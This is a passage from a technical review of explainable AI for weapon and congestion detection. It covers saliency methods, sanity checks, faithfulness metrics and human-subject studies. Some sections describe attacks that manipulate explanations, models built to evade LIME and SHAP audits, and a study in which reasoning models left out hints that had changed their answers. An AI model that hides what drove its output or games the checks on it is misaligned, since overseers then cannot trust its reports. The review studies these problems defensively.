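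A gradient measures sensitivity, which can differ from how much a pixel contributed to the output. In the linear congestion classifier, every weight is 0.015 or −0.015, so the gradient has the same size at every pixel and the map would look the same for a jam as for an empty road. Gradients can also almost vanish when a model is very confident. If the score is 1 / (1 + e^(−2*x*)), its slope is 0.5 at *x* = 0 but only 0.035 at *x* = 2. Lipton adds that moving a single pixel may produce a very different map.

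Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Grad-CAM*, works with larger features. A convolutional network, the usual type in older image classifiers, produces a set of feature maps, each of which records where in the picture a certain pattern occurs. Grad-CAM gives each feature map *A*ₖ a weight, which is its average gradient over the map's *Z* positions:

*α*ₖ = (1/*Z*) × the sum over all positions (*i*, *j*) of ∂*y* / ∂*A*ₖ(*i*, *j*).

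It then adds up the weighted maps and replaces negative totals with zero:

*L*(*i*, *j*) = max(0, the sum over *k* of *α*ₖ × *A*ₖ(*i*, *j*)).

Suppose one feature map responds to barrel-like shapes and has a weight of 0.5 for "gun", while another responds to leaves and has a weight of −0.2. At a position where their values are 4 and 3, the weighted total is 2 − 0.6 = 1.4, so the area is coloured. Where the values are 0 and 5, the total is −1, so the area stays blank. Grad-CAM takes *y* before the network converts it into a confidence score, because the conversion can flatten the gradients.

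The resulting map is coarse, with only 14 by 14 cells for the image classifier VGG-16. If the network receives the whole frame of the 90-degree camera used in earlier examples, each cell covers 2.9 m at a distance of 20 m. Several people can fit in one cell, so the map can't show which of them is holding the object. Selvaraju and colleagues therefore also multiplied this map by a finer gradient map and called the combination Guided Grad-CAM.

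Researchers used Grad-CAM to find a misleading cue in a VGG-16 network they had trained to distinguish doctors from nurses, using 250 pictures of each from an image search engine. The maps suggested that the network relied on faces and hairstyles. In the training pictures, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. When the researchers added female doctors and male nurses, keeping the number of pictures the same, accuracy on a more balanced test rose from 82% to 90%. The improvement supports their reading of the maps, and the developer with the green jackets could use the same procedure.

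Grad-CAM can produce a map for any label, including one that the model has rejected. Selvaraju and colleagues altered a picture of a cat and a dog so that the network labelled it "airliner" with a score above 0.9999. The maps for the cat and dog labels still marked the right animals, although the network's scores for those labels were almost zero. They saw this as a sign that Grad-CAM withstands such attacks. It also means that an operator who sees a hand highlighted on a map for "gun" can't infer from the map that the model detected a gun.

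### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation divides the output among the neurons of the previous layer, then repeats this layer by layer until every pixel has a share, called its relevance. Lapuschkin and colleagues used this method to find the tag in the horse photographs.

Hiley, Taylor and colleagues (2019), in *Discriminating Spatial and Temporal Relevance in Deep Taylor Decompositions*, give the rules for each type of layer. Let *z*ᵢⱼ be what neuron *i* contributes to neuron *j*, which is the value of neuron *i* times the weight of the connection. For the convolutional layers, leaving out constant terms, the relevance of neuron *i* is

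*R*ᵢ = the sum over *j* of (*α* × *z*⁺ᵢⱼ / Σ*z*⁺ − *β* × *z*⁻ᵢⱼ / Σ*z*⁻) × *R*ⱼ.

The plus signs mark positive contributions and the minus signs negative ones, and Σ adds up all contributions to neuron *j* with the same sign. Suppose neuron *j* has a relevance of 0.8 and receives contributions of 3, 1 and −2. With *α* = 2 and *β* = 1, the three neurons that feed into it get 1.2, 0.4 and −0.8, which again add up to 0.8. Where the network takes the largest of several values, the neuron with that value gets all the relevance, and where it takes an average, the neurons get equal shares.

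Deep Taylor decomposition is a version of this method that derives its rules mathematically. It approximates each neuron near a "root point", an input that would count neither for nor against the label. In the first layer, it also accounts for the limited range of pixel values, from 0 to 255.

The table compares what the methods need for one picture.

| Method | Access to the model | Approximate cost |
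|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Outputs | One run per covered part, plus one for the original |
| LIME | Outputs | Often hundreds or thousands of runs |
| Exact Shapley values | Outputs | 2ⁿ runs for *n* parts |
| Input gradients | Weights of a network with computable gradients | One forward and one backward pass |
| Grad-CAM | Weights and feature maps | One forward and part of a backward pass |
| Layer-wise relevance | Weights and a rule for each type of layer | One forward and one backward pass |

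An ally that can send pictures to a partner's model but can't obtain its weights has to use one of the top three methods. These are also the slowest, so the ally may not get a proper explanation until after the event.

### What a detector's box explains

An object detector's box shows the operator where to look, but it is a weak explanation of the model because it doesn't show which pixels led to the detection. Some of those pixels may lie outside the box, since detectors also use an object's surroundings. For example, a detector may draw a tight box around a surveyor's tripod and label it "rifle" because of a military vehicle next to the surveyor.

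The methods above need changes before they can explain a box. A detector may produce dozens of boxes for one picture, so anyone who wants an explanation must choose one and check whether the detector still produces it after each change to the picture. D-RISE, which Vitali Petsiuk and colleagues published in 2021, runs the detector on thousands of randomly masked copies. A masked copy counts for more if the detector still draws a similar box with a similar label. The resulting map can extend beyond the box, so it would show the influence of the military vehicle.

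Boxes drawn around detected cars explain a congestion report much better if the system calculated congestion from them than if a separate classifier produced the report. When the report is based on the boxes, a controller can count the boxed cars and see, for example, that the detector missed half the queue.

### Similar cases

A system can also show training pictures that the model treats as similar to the new one. Lipton describes the usual method, which compares the network's internal features for the new picture with those for each training picture and selects the nearest ones. If the pictures nearest to the surveyor's all show soldiers with rifles on their shoulders, the analyst has a hint about why the model was wrong.

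The London system used a simpler method. For a picture with a congestion rating of *p*, Harborne and colleagues displayed one training picture with a rating of about *p* − 0.1 and another with about *p* + 0.1. These examples help a controller learn what a given rating, such as 0.7, looks like. But they don't show why the model gave the picture its rating, because two pictures can have nearly the same rating for different reasons, perhaps a queue at a junction in one and a bus blocking the camera's view in the other.

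### Words, concepts and counterfactuals

Harborne and colleagues also turned saliency maps into lists of objects. They used LIME to find the most influential areas of a picture, hid everything else, and ran the car detector on what remained. The system could then report, for example, four cars as its reason for "congestion". An ally could read such a list without seeing the picture, and sending it would use much less network capacity than sending even a thumbnail. Software can also check whether the list is empty. If it is, the classifier may have relied on something irrelevant, and the system can refer the picture to a person.

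The number of listed cars had a rank correlation of 0.61 with the classifier's congestion rating, where 1 would mean that both put the pictures in the same order. The researchers took this as a sign that the lists were useful explanations. This is weak evidence, because congested roads contain more cars, so a count from randomly chosen areas might also rise with the rating even if the classifier relied on something else. Comparing the two counts would show whether the saliency map added anything.

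Concept methods test whether a model uses an idea that people have chosen. In the method that Been Kim and colleagues published in 2018, the developer collects pictures that show a concept, such as green jackets, and random pictures that don't. She finds the direction *c* in the network's internal features that best separates the two groups. For each picture of a rifle, she then checks whether moving its features slightly in that direction would raise the rifle score:

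concept score = the share of rifle pictures for which (gradient of *y*) · *c* > 0.

If green jackets had no consistent effect, the share should be close to the share for random directions, so 0.9 would be a warning if random directions gave about 0.5. The result describes how the model treats rifles in general, so it is more useful to the developer than to an analyst with one alert. The method also finds only the concepts that somebody thought to test.

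A counterfactual explanation shows a change that would have led to a different output. For example, the surveyor's score might have fallen from 0.91 to 0.20 if the tripod's legs had been open. Selvaraju and colleagues proposed a visual version that reverses the sign of Grad-CAM's gradients to highlight areas that lower the score for a label. In the picture of the dog and cat, the map for "dog" therefore highlights the cat.

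Like a counterfactual, an adversarial example changes a model's output, often with a much smaller change to the input. The analyst would learn from it only that an invisible pattern turns "rifle" into "tripod", which doesn't help her judge what the man at the gate is carrying. A useful counterfactual must therefore be something that could really have happened, and she needs a way to check that it would have changed the model's output.

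### Stated uncertainty

A system can also report how uncertain it is and why. Barrett-Powell and colleagues designed their map display to separate two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the data, such as a blurred picture, and a closer camera can reduce it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in the model's training, for instance if it included no pictures of snow. A sharper view of the same snow may not help, so the operator should rely more on her own judgement or another source. Both kinds could produce a score of 0.6, so she can't decide what to do next from the score alone. These uncertainty estimates can also be wrong, like the confidence scores discussed earlier.

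### Explanation as a conversation

DAIS ITA researchers wanted users to be able to ask for different kinds of explanation in turn. *Achieving Useful AI Explanations in a High-Tempo Complex Environment* (Braines, Preece and Harborne, 2019) treats explanation as part of a conversation, with a common way to represent different systems' explanations.

The London system could report that a location appeared congested and add whether traffic was flowing. A controller who asked why could get a saliency map, a list of cars, similar pictures or the speed rule. If the classifier and the rule disagreed, the system could report both findings in one sentence. The two ratings had a rank correlation of only 0.41, so they often ordered the scenes differently.

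Barrett-Powell and colleagues also added a chat panel to their map display. In their published example, the user types a request to switch the map between showing the types of sensor and showing the countries that own them. The panel is a convenient way to control the display, but the example doesn't test whether asking questions about a detection helps people understand it better.

Researchers are still debating how much the conversation around an explanation affects how well it works. Mathur and Desai (2026) argue in *Explanations as Dialogues* that it does have an effect, but that most research studies explanations as fixed objects. They support this with three illustrative scenarios and present it as a provocation to other researchers. If they are right, an experiment with a saliency map on a screen may not predict how an officer will react when she can question the system.

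### Rules that combine detections

A single detection may mean little until the system connects it with others. Barrett-Powell and colleagues' platform uses neural networks to detect simple events, each from one sensor. A program then combines simple events in space and time into complex events, using written rules and the event calculus, a form of logic for reasoning about what happens when.

Suppose a rule reports a possible attack if a microphone detects a shot and a camera within 200 metres detects people running less than 30 seconds later. If the two detections have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.7 of being correct and their errors are independent, the probability that both are correct is 0.56. An officer who asks why the system reported an attack can see the rule, the two sensors and the times. She can also dispute the report, for example because a marathon has just started with a pistol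 shot.

The rules are transparent but depend on detections that are not. If the microphone's network mistakes a car backfiring for a shot, the rule will pass on the mistake, and its explanation will still be clear and logical. The officer therefore also must be able to open the picture or recording behind each simple event.

The approach also helps when training examples are scarce, as they are for the situations that interest a coalition. This is partly why Preece, Braines and colleagues (2021) combined neural networks with rules in *Coalition situational understanding via explainable neuro-symbolic reasoning and learning*. There are few videos of attacks on marathons, for example, but networks can learn to recognise shots and running people from other recordings, and an expert can write the rule for identifying an attack. DAIS researchers also demonstrated a program that learned such rules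 from examples.

### Explaining activity in video with sound

Some networks recognise activities by treating a short video clip as one block of pixels with a width, a height and a duration. An ordinary saliency map of that block doesn't separate the influence of appearance from that of motion.

In 2019, Hiley and colleagues used subtraction to separate the relevance of motion from that of appearance. They repeated a single frame until it filled a clip, computed a deep Taylor map of this frozen clip, and subtracted it from the map of the real one. For a video of a man doing pull-ups, most of what remained was on his head and torso. Given frozen clips made from four frames of the same video, the network identified the activity as wall push-ups, a golf swing and, twice, a weightlifting exercise, so the motion clearly mattered. But the network had not been trained on frozen clips, and the two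 maps did not add up to the original one.

Hiley, Preece and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Motion Relevance for Activity Recognition in Video Deep Learning Models*, replaced subtraction with a filter called selective relevance. They took the relevance *R* of every pixel in every frame and calculated how sharply it changed over time:

*G* = *h* ∗ *R*,

where *h* is a filter that finds edges, applied along the time axis, and ∗ means sliding it over the block. They kept the relevance only where *G* was above a threshold, which they set at four standard deviations. Because the filter works on the relevance and not on the video, a tree that waves in the wind disappears from the map if it has no bearing on the label.

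The test of the filter used 1,010 videos of sports and other activities. The table gives the share of highlighted pixels that lay in moving areas, the share of the original relevance that the filter kept, and the time needed to produce an explanation.

| Map | In moving areas, before and after | Relevance kept | Time before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Taylor | 28%, 41% | 10.5% | 1.2 ms, 1.7 ms |
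| Grad-CAM | 28%, 36% | 2.6% | 136 ms, 137 ms |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 43%, 46% | 36.9% | 246 ms, 247 ms |

The filter adds less than about a millisecond, which is fast enough for live video. The large gap in running time between deep Taylor and Grad-CAM is odd, since both need about one forward and one backward pass. It may be due to the software or how the researchers measured the time.

A filter that keeps only changing areas should favour moving pixels, so the rise in their share is less impressive than it looks. Even after filtering, more than half of the highlighted pixels lay outside moving areas. The researchers also concluded that their network relied mainly on the background, because about 90% of the relevance in the deep Taylor maps barely changed over time. That is plausible, but an important object may hardly move during a clip that lasts only about half a second.

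A motion filter may remove the evidence for either kind of detection. If a man stands still and aims a rifle, the filter may remove the rifle from the explanation even though its shape produced the label. In a traffic jam, the stationary cars are the evidence, but the filter could remove them and leave only the few that are moving. An operator should therefore be able to see the unfiltered map as well.

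Taylor, Hiley and colleagues then applied the separation of changing from unchanging information to a network that processes video and audio together (*VADR*, 2020). In *Explainable Multimodal Activity Recognition for Interpretable Coalition Situational Understanding* (2020), Hiley, Taylor and colleagues did the same with the selective relevance filter, in a method called selective audio-visual relevance (SAVR). SAVR can mark the moments in a soundtrack that most affected the label, and show whether the picture or the sound had more influence.

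In the city shooting on Barrett-Powell and colleagues' map display, the picture had more influence than the sound. The researchers explain that the sound of the gunshots in that recording was out of context, so the display showed the visual explanation. In an example from DAIS ITA's *Real-Time Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, the method highlighted the origin of an explosion and parts of the front edge of the debris cloud. DAIS ITA tested the technique with several designs of video network and put it at technology readiness level 3 to 4, which roughly means it had worked in the laboratory.

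DAIS ITA also suggests that SAVR guards against deception, because an attacker would have to fake both the picture and the sound and make the false explanation plausible. This depends on how the network combines picture and sound. If the picture alone can make the network output "shooting", an attacker needs to fake only the picture. The explanation would still help if it showed the officer that the sound had contributed nothing and she knew that a real shot should have been loud.

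### Reasons written by vision-language models

By 2025 and 2026, developers could get a written explanation by asking a vision-language model for one. The recent systems described earlier use these models to write security reports about possible threats and to reason step by step about highway congestion. An officer may find a sentence such as "the man is holding a pistol in his right hand" easier to use than a coloured map, and can ask follow-up questions.

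A written explanation may have little to do with the cause of the alert. If an object detector raises the alarm and a separate vision-language model writes the report, the report can describe the picture correctly, but it can't show why the detector gave a box a score of, say, 0.91.

A model that both labels a picture and explains the label can still give an explanation that doesn't show how it chose the label. Such a model writes one word at a time, and each word depends on the picture, the question and the words already written. If it writes "armed" first and the reason afterwards, the reason can't have caused the label. The model may mention a weapon only because people who write "armed" usually go on to mention one. If it writes its reasoning first, the reasoning can affect the label, but the label may still depend on something the model never mentions.

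Lipton described the same risk in 2016 in an earlier system, where one model chose actions in a game and a second learned to explain them using human players' explanations. The second model's training rewarded explanations that resembled the players', whether or not they matched how the first model had chosen its actions. Lipton warned that developers who adjust explanations until users like them may end up with plausible but misleading ones.

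A language model can write fluent reasoning that leaves out something that affected its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic put hints about the answer into multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. Newer models have since replaced both, and the questions were text rather than camera pictures, so the percentages don't carry over to weapon alerts.

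An operator can sometimes recognise an invented detail from the size of the object. With the earlier 90-degree camera, a trigger guard 4 cm wide spans about two pixels at 20 m. That is too few to show its shape, so any description of the shape must be based on what pistols usually look like. A developer can also test an explanation by covering the object named in it and running the model again. If the label stays "armed" with the supposed pistol covered, the pistol was probably not the reason, or at least not the only one.

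The true cause of a model's output often matters less to a traffic controller than to an officer. If the model writes that roadworks have closed the left lane, the controller can check the video or call the contractor, and a correct sentence is useful however the model produced it. An officer can also check whether a man is holding a pistol, but she may have to approach him to do so, possibly with her gun drawn.

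## Whether explanations are accurate, and whether they help people decide

An explanation that marks a man's hand with a coloured patch can misrepresent what the model computed. Even an accurate explanation may not help an officer make a better decision. Researchers can test much of an explanation's accuracy with software alone, but they need experiments with people to find out whether it helps.

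### Replacing a network's learned weights

Everything a network has learned is in its weights, so an explanation of what it learned should change when the weights do. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned this idea into a test:

1. Compute a saliency map for a picture using the trained network.
2. Replace the weights in the layer nearest the output with random numbers and compute the map again.
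3. Do the same to the next layer down, and continue until every weight is random.
4. Measure how similar each new map is to the original.

A network with random weights can't distinguish a rifle from a tripod. If its saliency map still highlights the rifle as neatly as the trained network's map does, the maps reflect the image rather than what the trained network learned.

The researchers ran the test on a large classifier of everyday photographs and on smaller networks that recognised digits and clothes.

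| Method | What happened to the map | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradients | It changed | Passed |
| Grad-CAM | It changed | Passed |
| Guided backpropagation, which drops negative gradients at each layer | It hardly changed | Failed |
| Guided Grad-CAM | It hardly changed | Failed |
| Gradient × input, and integrated gradients, which averages gradients over faded copies of the picture | It looked similar, but positive and negative areas were scrambled | Unclear |

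Guided Grad-CAM failed because of the fine gradient map that makes it sharper than plain Grad-CAM. In the video tests by Hiley and colleagues, it placed the largest share of its highlights on moving areas. A moving body has clear outlines, so the method might have done nearly as well on an untrained network.

The unclear cases show the risk of judging maps by eye. Both methods multiply the gradients by the picture's pixel values, so the outline of a bird remained visible even after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers. An analyst who looked only at the strength of the colours could have mistaken the map for a good explanation.

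In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. The network did no better than chance on new pictures, but guided backpropagation still marked most of each digit, as if the network had recognised it.

The researchers compared such maps with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without any model or training. In weapon detection, a map that only traced edges would mark the rifle every time, because a rifle has long, sharp edges. If the model was relying on a green jacket instead, an engineer would never discover this from the map.

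*Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies both tests to object detectors. The results depended more on the detector than on the explanation method, so a buyer can't assume that Grad-CAM will pass on their detector because it passed on another classifier.

### Objections to the test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the choice of pictures can decide the result of a test that compares saliency maps from trained and random networks. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture, so both networks may respond to it, and correct maps for the two would then look the same.

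They therefore put two photographs side by side in each picture, such as an espresso and a baboon, where only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation marked both halves when the network had random weights but only the espresso when the network was trained, so it passed. A fair test for a rifle detector would likewise use a man with a rifle standing next to a man with a tripod, because a close-up of a rifle contains little else to mark.

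Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) raised two further problems in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. First, random noise gets an excellent score because two noisy maps have almost nothing in common, even though noise explains nothing. Second, when testers randomise only the upper layers, the lower layers still work as before. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of plain grass, the upper layers can't make the output depend on it, so a faithful map should leave the grass blank both before and after randomisation.

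Binder and colleagues also covered parts of pictures to test which maps best predicted the resulting change in the model's score. Guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation clearly beat the plain gradient, although they had done worse in the randomisation test.

Neither paper disputes that an explanation must depend on the model. The objections show that engineers shouldn't rank methods by how much their maps change. But a map that stays the same on a fair picture after every weight is randomized can't help an engineer find out what her detector learned.

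### Measures of accuracy that disagree

Covering pixels is the usual way to measure faithfulness. The tester removes the pixels that a map ranks as most relevant, a few at a time, and records how far the score falls. With *f*₀ as the original score and *f*ₖ as the score after *k* steps, the measure for one picture is

(1 / (*L* + 1)) × the sum of (*f*₀ − *f*ₖ) over *L* steps.

If removing the most relevant pixels in three steps lowers the score for "gun" from 0.9 to 0.7, 0.4 and then 0.2, the average drop is (0 + 0.2 + 0.5 + 0.7) / 4 = 0.35, counting the starting point as a drop of zero. A larger average suggests a better relevance map. The tester can also remove the least relevant pixels first, in which case a good map should give a small average.

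In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, DAIS researchers Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) checked whether such measures agree with one another. They scored four saliency methods and an edge detector on 10,000 small photographs. When they removed the most relevant pixels first, either gradient × input or SHAP, a program that estimates Shapley values, scored best, depending on whether they replaced the pixels with an average colour or random ones. When they removed the least relevant pixels first, the ranking reversed, and the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition scored best, even though the edge detector does not use the model being explained.

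The ranking also varied from picture to picture. Tomsett and colleagues measured this with Krippendorff's *α*, which is 1 if every picture gives the same ranking and 0 if the agreement is no better than chance. Researchers often consider values below 0.65 unreliable, and the highest value here was 0.48. An engineer who picks the method with the best average therefore can't expect it to give the most faithful map for a particular picture. The researchers tested only one network and warned against applying the figures to others.

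Newer evidence supports the same conclusion. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) tested saliency maps on a network for detecting tumours in breast scans. They removed patches in order of relevance and averaged the network's remaining confidence, where lower is better.

| How they removed patches | Grad-CAM order | Random order |
|---|---|---|
| Painting them black | 0.347 | 0.355 |
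| Painting them white | 0.332 | 0.409 |
| Excluding them from the network's calculation | 0.336 | 0.512 |

Grad-CAM looks hardly better than guessing when tested with black patches, but good when the patches are excluded. Black patches are so unlike a scan that they probably disturb the network wherever they are. The test had only 116 samples, and the network was right on just 57% of them, so the exact values may not carry over to a better model. But a rifle detector could have the same problem with grey squares.

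*Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (2026) describes a more careful audit that includes controls. The audit compares saliency maps with a map of conspicuous spots made from the image alone, and with maps from networks with random weights. It also measures the effect of filling in the suspicious area from the surrounding tissue, and subtracts the average effect of filling in regions of the same shape elsewhere.

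A tester could check a gun detector's saliency map by editing the image and measuring how the detector's score changes. Suppose that replacing a pistol with matching background lowers the score by 0.51, while replacing pistol-shaped areas elsewhere lowers it by 0.06 on average. The pistol then accounts for 0.45 of the drop, and the editing itself for the rest. Because this measures the model directly, the tester can use it to check whether the saliency map is right about the pistol's importance.

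### Explanations as a sign of an attack

An explanation might look odd after an adversarial attack even when the confidence score looks normal. Tomsett and colleagues argued in *Why the Failure?* that interpretability and adversarial attacks are linked, so insights into one can help researchers understand the other.

An analyst would find it hard to use an odd map as a warning of an attack, because she has no clean copy of the picture to compare it with. Attacks are also rare, so most warnings could be false. Suppose a check on the maps catches 80% of attacks and wrongly flags 5% of ordinary pictures. If one picture in 1,000 is an attack, only about one flag in 63 will be right.

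Adversarial attacks are more useful to an engineer than to the analyst at the gate, who lacks the time and the original pictures. The engineer can learn what the model depends on by studying which small changes to a picture change its label.

### Choosing what the explanation shows

An attacker can also leave the label alone and change only the explanation. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, started with a picture *x* and a map *t* that they wanted the software to display. They then searched for an altered picture *x*′ that made this sum as small as possible:

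|*h*(*x*′) − *t*|² + *γ* × |*g*(*x*′) − *g*(*x*)|².

Here *h* is the explanation map and *g* is the network's output. The first term moves the map towards a chosen target, the second keeps the output the same, and *γ* sets the balance between them. After a few thousand small steps, a picture of a dog had the explanation map of a cat picture but still looked like the same dog to a person. The researchers did this with 100 pictures for each of six explanation methods, and the predicted label never changed. In one example, they made the map show a message that the explanation had been manipulated.

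A two-pixel example shows why such an attack works. Suppose a network outputs the larger of *x*₁ and *x*₂. If the input changes from (0.501, 0.500) to (0.500, 0.501), the output stays at 0.501, but the gradient map, which marked only the first pixel, now marks only the second. This happens because the output has a sharp bend where the two values are equal, and the gradient changes abruptly there. Large networks have very many such bends, so there is usually one near the input that an attacker can use.

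Dombrowski and colleagues proposed rounding off the bends when computing the explanation. In the example, moderate rounding would give each pixel close to half the credit on both sides of the bend. Rounding made the maps much harder to manipulate, even for an attacker who knew about the defence, and it needs only one forward and one backward pass. But the explanation then describes a slightly smoother network than the one that raised the alert, so it may be somewhat less faithful.

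Vadillo, Santana and Lozano (2021), in *When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples*, reviewed how attackers can change a model's label, its explanation or both when a person sees the two together. Changing both could be the most dangerous for a weapon alert, because a harmless object would be labelled "gun" and highlighted in a way that appears to support the label. Vadillo and colleagues also describe an attack that makes a model confirm an expert's mistake. For example, if an analyst wrongly decided that a man was unarmed, the model would also classify him as unarmed.

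The owner of a model can build it so that its explanations mislead. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) proves that a designer can choose a model's gradients without changing its outputs on realistic pictures. Suppose every camera picture has a black border with a value of 0. If the designer adds 100 times the value of a border pixel to the score, the results stay the same, since 100 × 0 is 0, but the gradient map now marks that border pixel more strongly than anything else.

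Methods that use only the model's outputs are vulnerable too. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) summarises earlier work in which researchers built models that discriminated on real data but looked harmless under LIME and a common version of SHAP. These methods run the model on altered copies of an input, and a model can be trained to detect such copies and give harmless outputs for them. An ally who receives a detector with reassuring explanations should therefore test it on their own realistic pictures, such as the same man with a rifle and with a tripod.

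An attack can also change a vision-language model's explanation without changing its prediction. *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (Babadi and Karimipour, 2026) describes such an attack on CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a description. In one case CLIP still labelled a picture "bench", but its heatmap moved from the bench to the background. On one large photo collection, the most strongly marked areas before and after the attack overlapped with an IoU of only 0.45 to 0.55, while no label's probability changed by more than 0.004. On another collection the heatmaps changed less, with an IoU of 0.73 to 0.87. The attacker needs the model's gradients, which anyone can compute for CLIP because its weights are public.

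*eXIAA* (2025) reports a related attack on three explanation methods for ordinary classifiers. The altered pictures changed the classifiers' explanations even when the labels stayed the same, so an unchanged label is not evidence that the explanation is sound.

### Levels of evaluation and δ-interpretability

None of the tests so far involve the person who has to decide. Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim distinguished three levels of evaluation in *Towards a Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017).

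| Level | Who takes part | Example for a weapon alert |
|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | Real users on the real task | Guards respond to staged alerts at their own gate |
| Human-grounded | Other people on a simpler task | Online volunteers judge whether a picture shows a gun |
| Functionally grounded | Nobody | Software removes pixels and records the score |

The easier levels of evaluation are useful only if they predict the results of the one that is hardest to run. Giang Nguyen, Daeyoung Kim and Anh Nguyen tested this link in 2021 with 320 lay people and 11 experts, who accepted or rejected a classifier's labels for photographs. The automatic scores of saliency maps poorly predicted how well people did with them. On a hard task, telling dog breeds apart, people who saw the maps did worse than the classifier alone.

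Amit Dhurandhar and colleagues at IBM proposed a way to put a number on the benefit in 2017. An explanation is *δ*-interpretable for a particular user if

error with the explanation ≤ *δ* × error without it.

The explanation helps if *δ* is below 1, and it helps more as *δ* gets smaller. In an invented example, a guard reviews 100 staged alerts without explanations and a comparable set with them.

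| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Unarmed people reported to the police | 16 | 8 |
| Real guns dismissed | 4 | 7 |
| All errors | 20 | 15 |
| Cost if a dismissed gun counts as ten false reports | 56 | 78 |

If every error counts equally, *δ* is 15/20, or 0.75, and the explanation seems to help. If dismissing a gun is ten times as bad as making a false report, *δ* is 78/56, or 1.39, and the explanation does harm. The result also applies only to this guard and these alerts, and *δ* could be quite different for an engineer using the same maps to debug the detector.

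### Whether explanations help people reject wrong outputs

For *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues asked about 1,600 online workers to judge product reviews or answer questions from a law school entrance test. The workers received advice from an AI about as accurate as they were, and some also saw explanations for the advice. The advice improved their results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. Workers who saw explanations were more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong.

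The harm from such an effect depends on how often the system is right. Suppose a reviewer sees 1,000 weapon alerts, of which five show real guns, and she normally accepts 90% of the real ones and 10% of the false ones. If explanations raise both rates by five percentage points, she sends the police to about 50 more false alarms and finds an average of 0.25 more guns. With 1,000 congestion reports, of which 750 are correct, the same change would add about 38 correct acceptances and 12 wrong ones, which a traffic controller could tolerate.

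Visual explanations also don't seem to help people decide. For *HIVE* (2022), Sunnie Kim and colleagues showed nearly 1,000 people visual explanations from four methods, including Grad-CAM. The explanations made people trust wrong labels as well as right ones, and people couldn't use them to tell the two apart. In 2020 Eric Chu, Deb Roy and Jacob Andreas asked people to guess ages from photographs of faces with a model's help. Seeing the model's guess made people more accurate, but saliency maps, including random ones, made no significant difference.

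Experts may not do much better. For *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Sarah Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 American clinicians short case descriptions with chest X-rays. Some also received an AI's diagnosis, with or without a heatmap. The researchers had deliberately biased some models, for example by making them rely on the patient's age.

| Help | Change in accuracy from 73% |
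|---|---|
| Normal AI | +2.9 points |
| Normal AI with heatmap | +4.4 points |
| Biased AI | −11.3 points |
| Biased AI with heatmap | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps for the biased models often highlighted irrelevant parts of the picture, which should have warned the clinicians. Yet the clinicians recovered only about two of the eleven points they had lost, a difference that could be due to chance. This experiment is perhaps the closest to a weapon alert, since trained people had to judge an image with a heatmap over it, although the clinicians could take their time.

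Some explanations reduce overreliance on AI. In five experiments with 731 people, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) had a simulated AI suggest the exit of a maze. Explanations helped people reject wrong suggestions when the maze was hard and the explanation was easy to check. A coloured patch over a blurred hand is not easy to check, because the reviewer still has to work out what the hand is holding. A sharp close-up next to similar pictures of phones and pistols might be.

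Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021) tested designs that made people think before relying on an AI's advice, for instance by having them decide before seeing it. In a test with 199 people choosing healthier ingredients for meals, these designs reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. A police force that chose software by asking officers which design they preferred could easily choose one that does less to prevent overreliance.

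Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) reviewed 106 experiments and found that people working with an AI did worse on average than whichever of the two did better alone. Whether the AI explained its output made no significant difference. An average over such varied tasks can hide cases where explanations help, like the maze, but it gives little reason to expect that a saliency map will make a reviewer's decisions safer.

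### Military and security tasks

The largest research effort was the Explainable AI programme, which DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran from 2017 to 2021. Its experiments involved about 12,700 people, most of them online and unsupervised. In a 2021 retrospective, David Gunning and colleagues concluded that users prefer systems that explain their decisions, but that explanations improve performance only on tasks hard enough for people to need them. They also found that the effort of interpreting an explanation can hinder users.

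According to the retrospective, explanations helped most when the AI was wrong, which seems to contradict Bansal's results. The results may differ because the tasks and explanations differed, as the maze experiments suggest. The DARPA teams were testing systems they had built themselves, so independent trials would be stronger evidence.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries for automation bias. Participants tried to identify aircraft and could change their answers after advice from a person or an AI. Those who knew the least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew the most. A short course on AI could therefore make a guard more trusting without making her better at spotting errors. However, the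 participants were members of the public, and the experiment tested advice rather than explanations.

Colin Holbrook and colleagues (2024) studied something closer to the decision to use force. In two experiments, 558 people briefly saw pictures and said whether each showed enemies or civilians, and then whether to fire. A robot gave random opinions. When it disagreed, people reversed their judgement in most cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%. The robot offered no evidence, so its disagreement alone was enough to change people's minds. Trained soldiers with real responsibility might be harder to sway, but participants could no longer see the picture when the robot spoke, and guards are often in the same position when they receive an alert.

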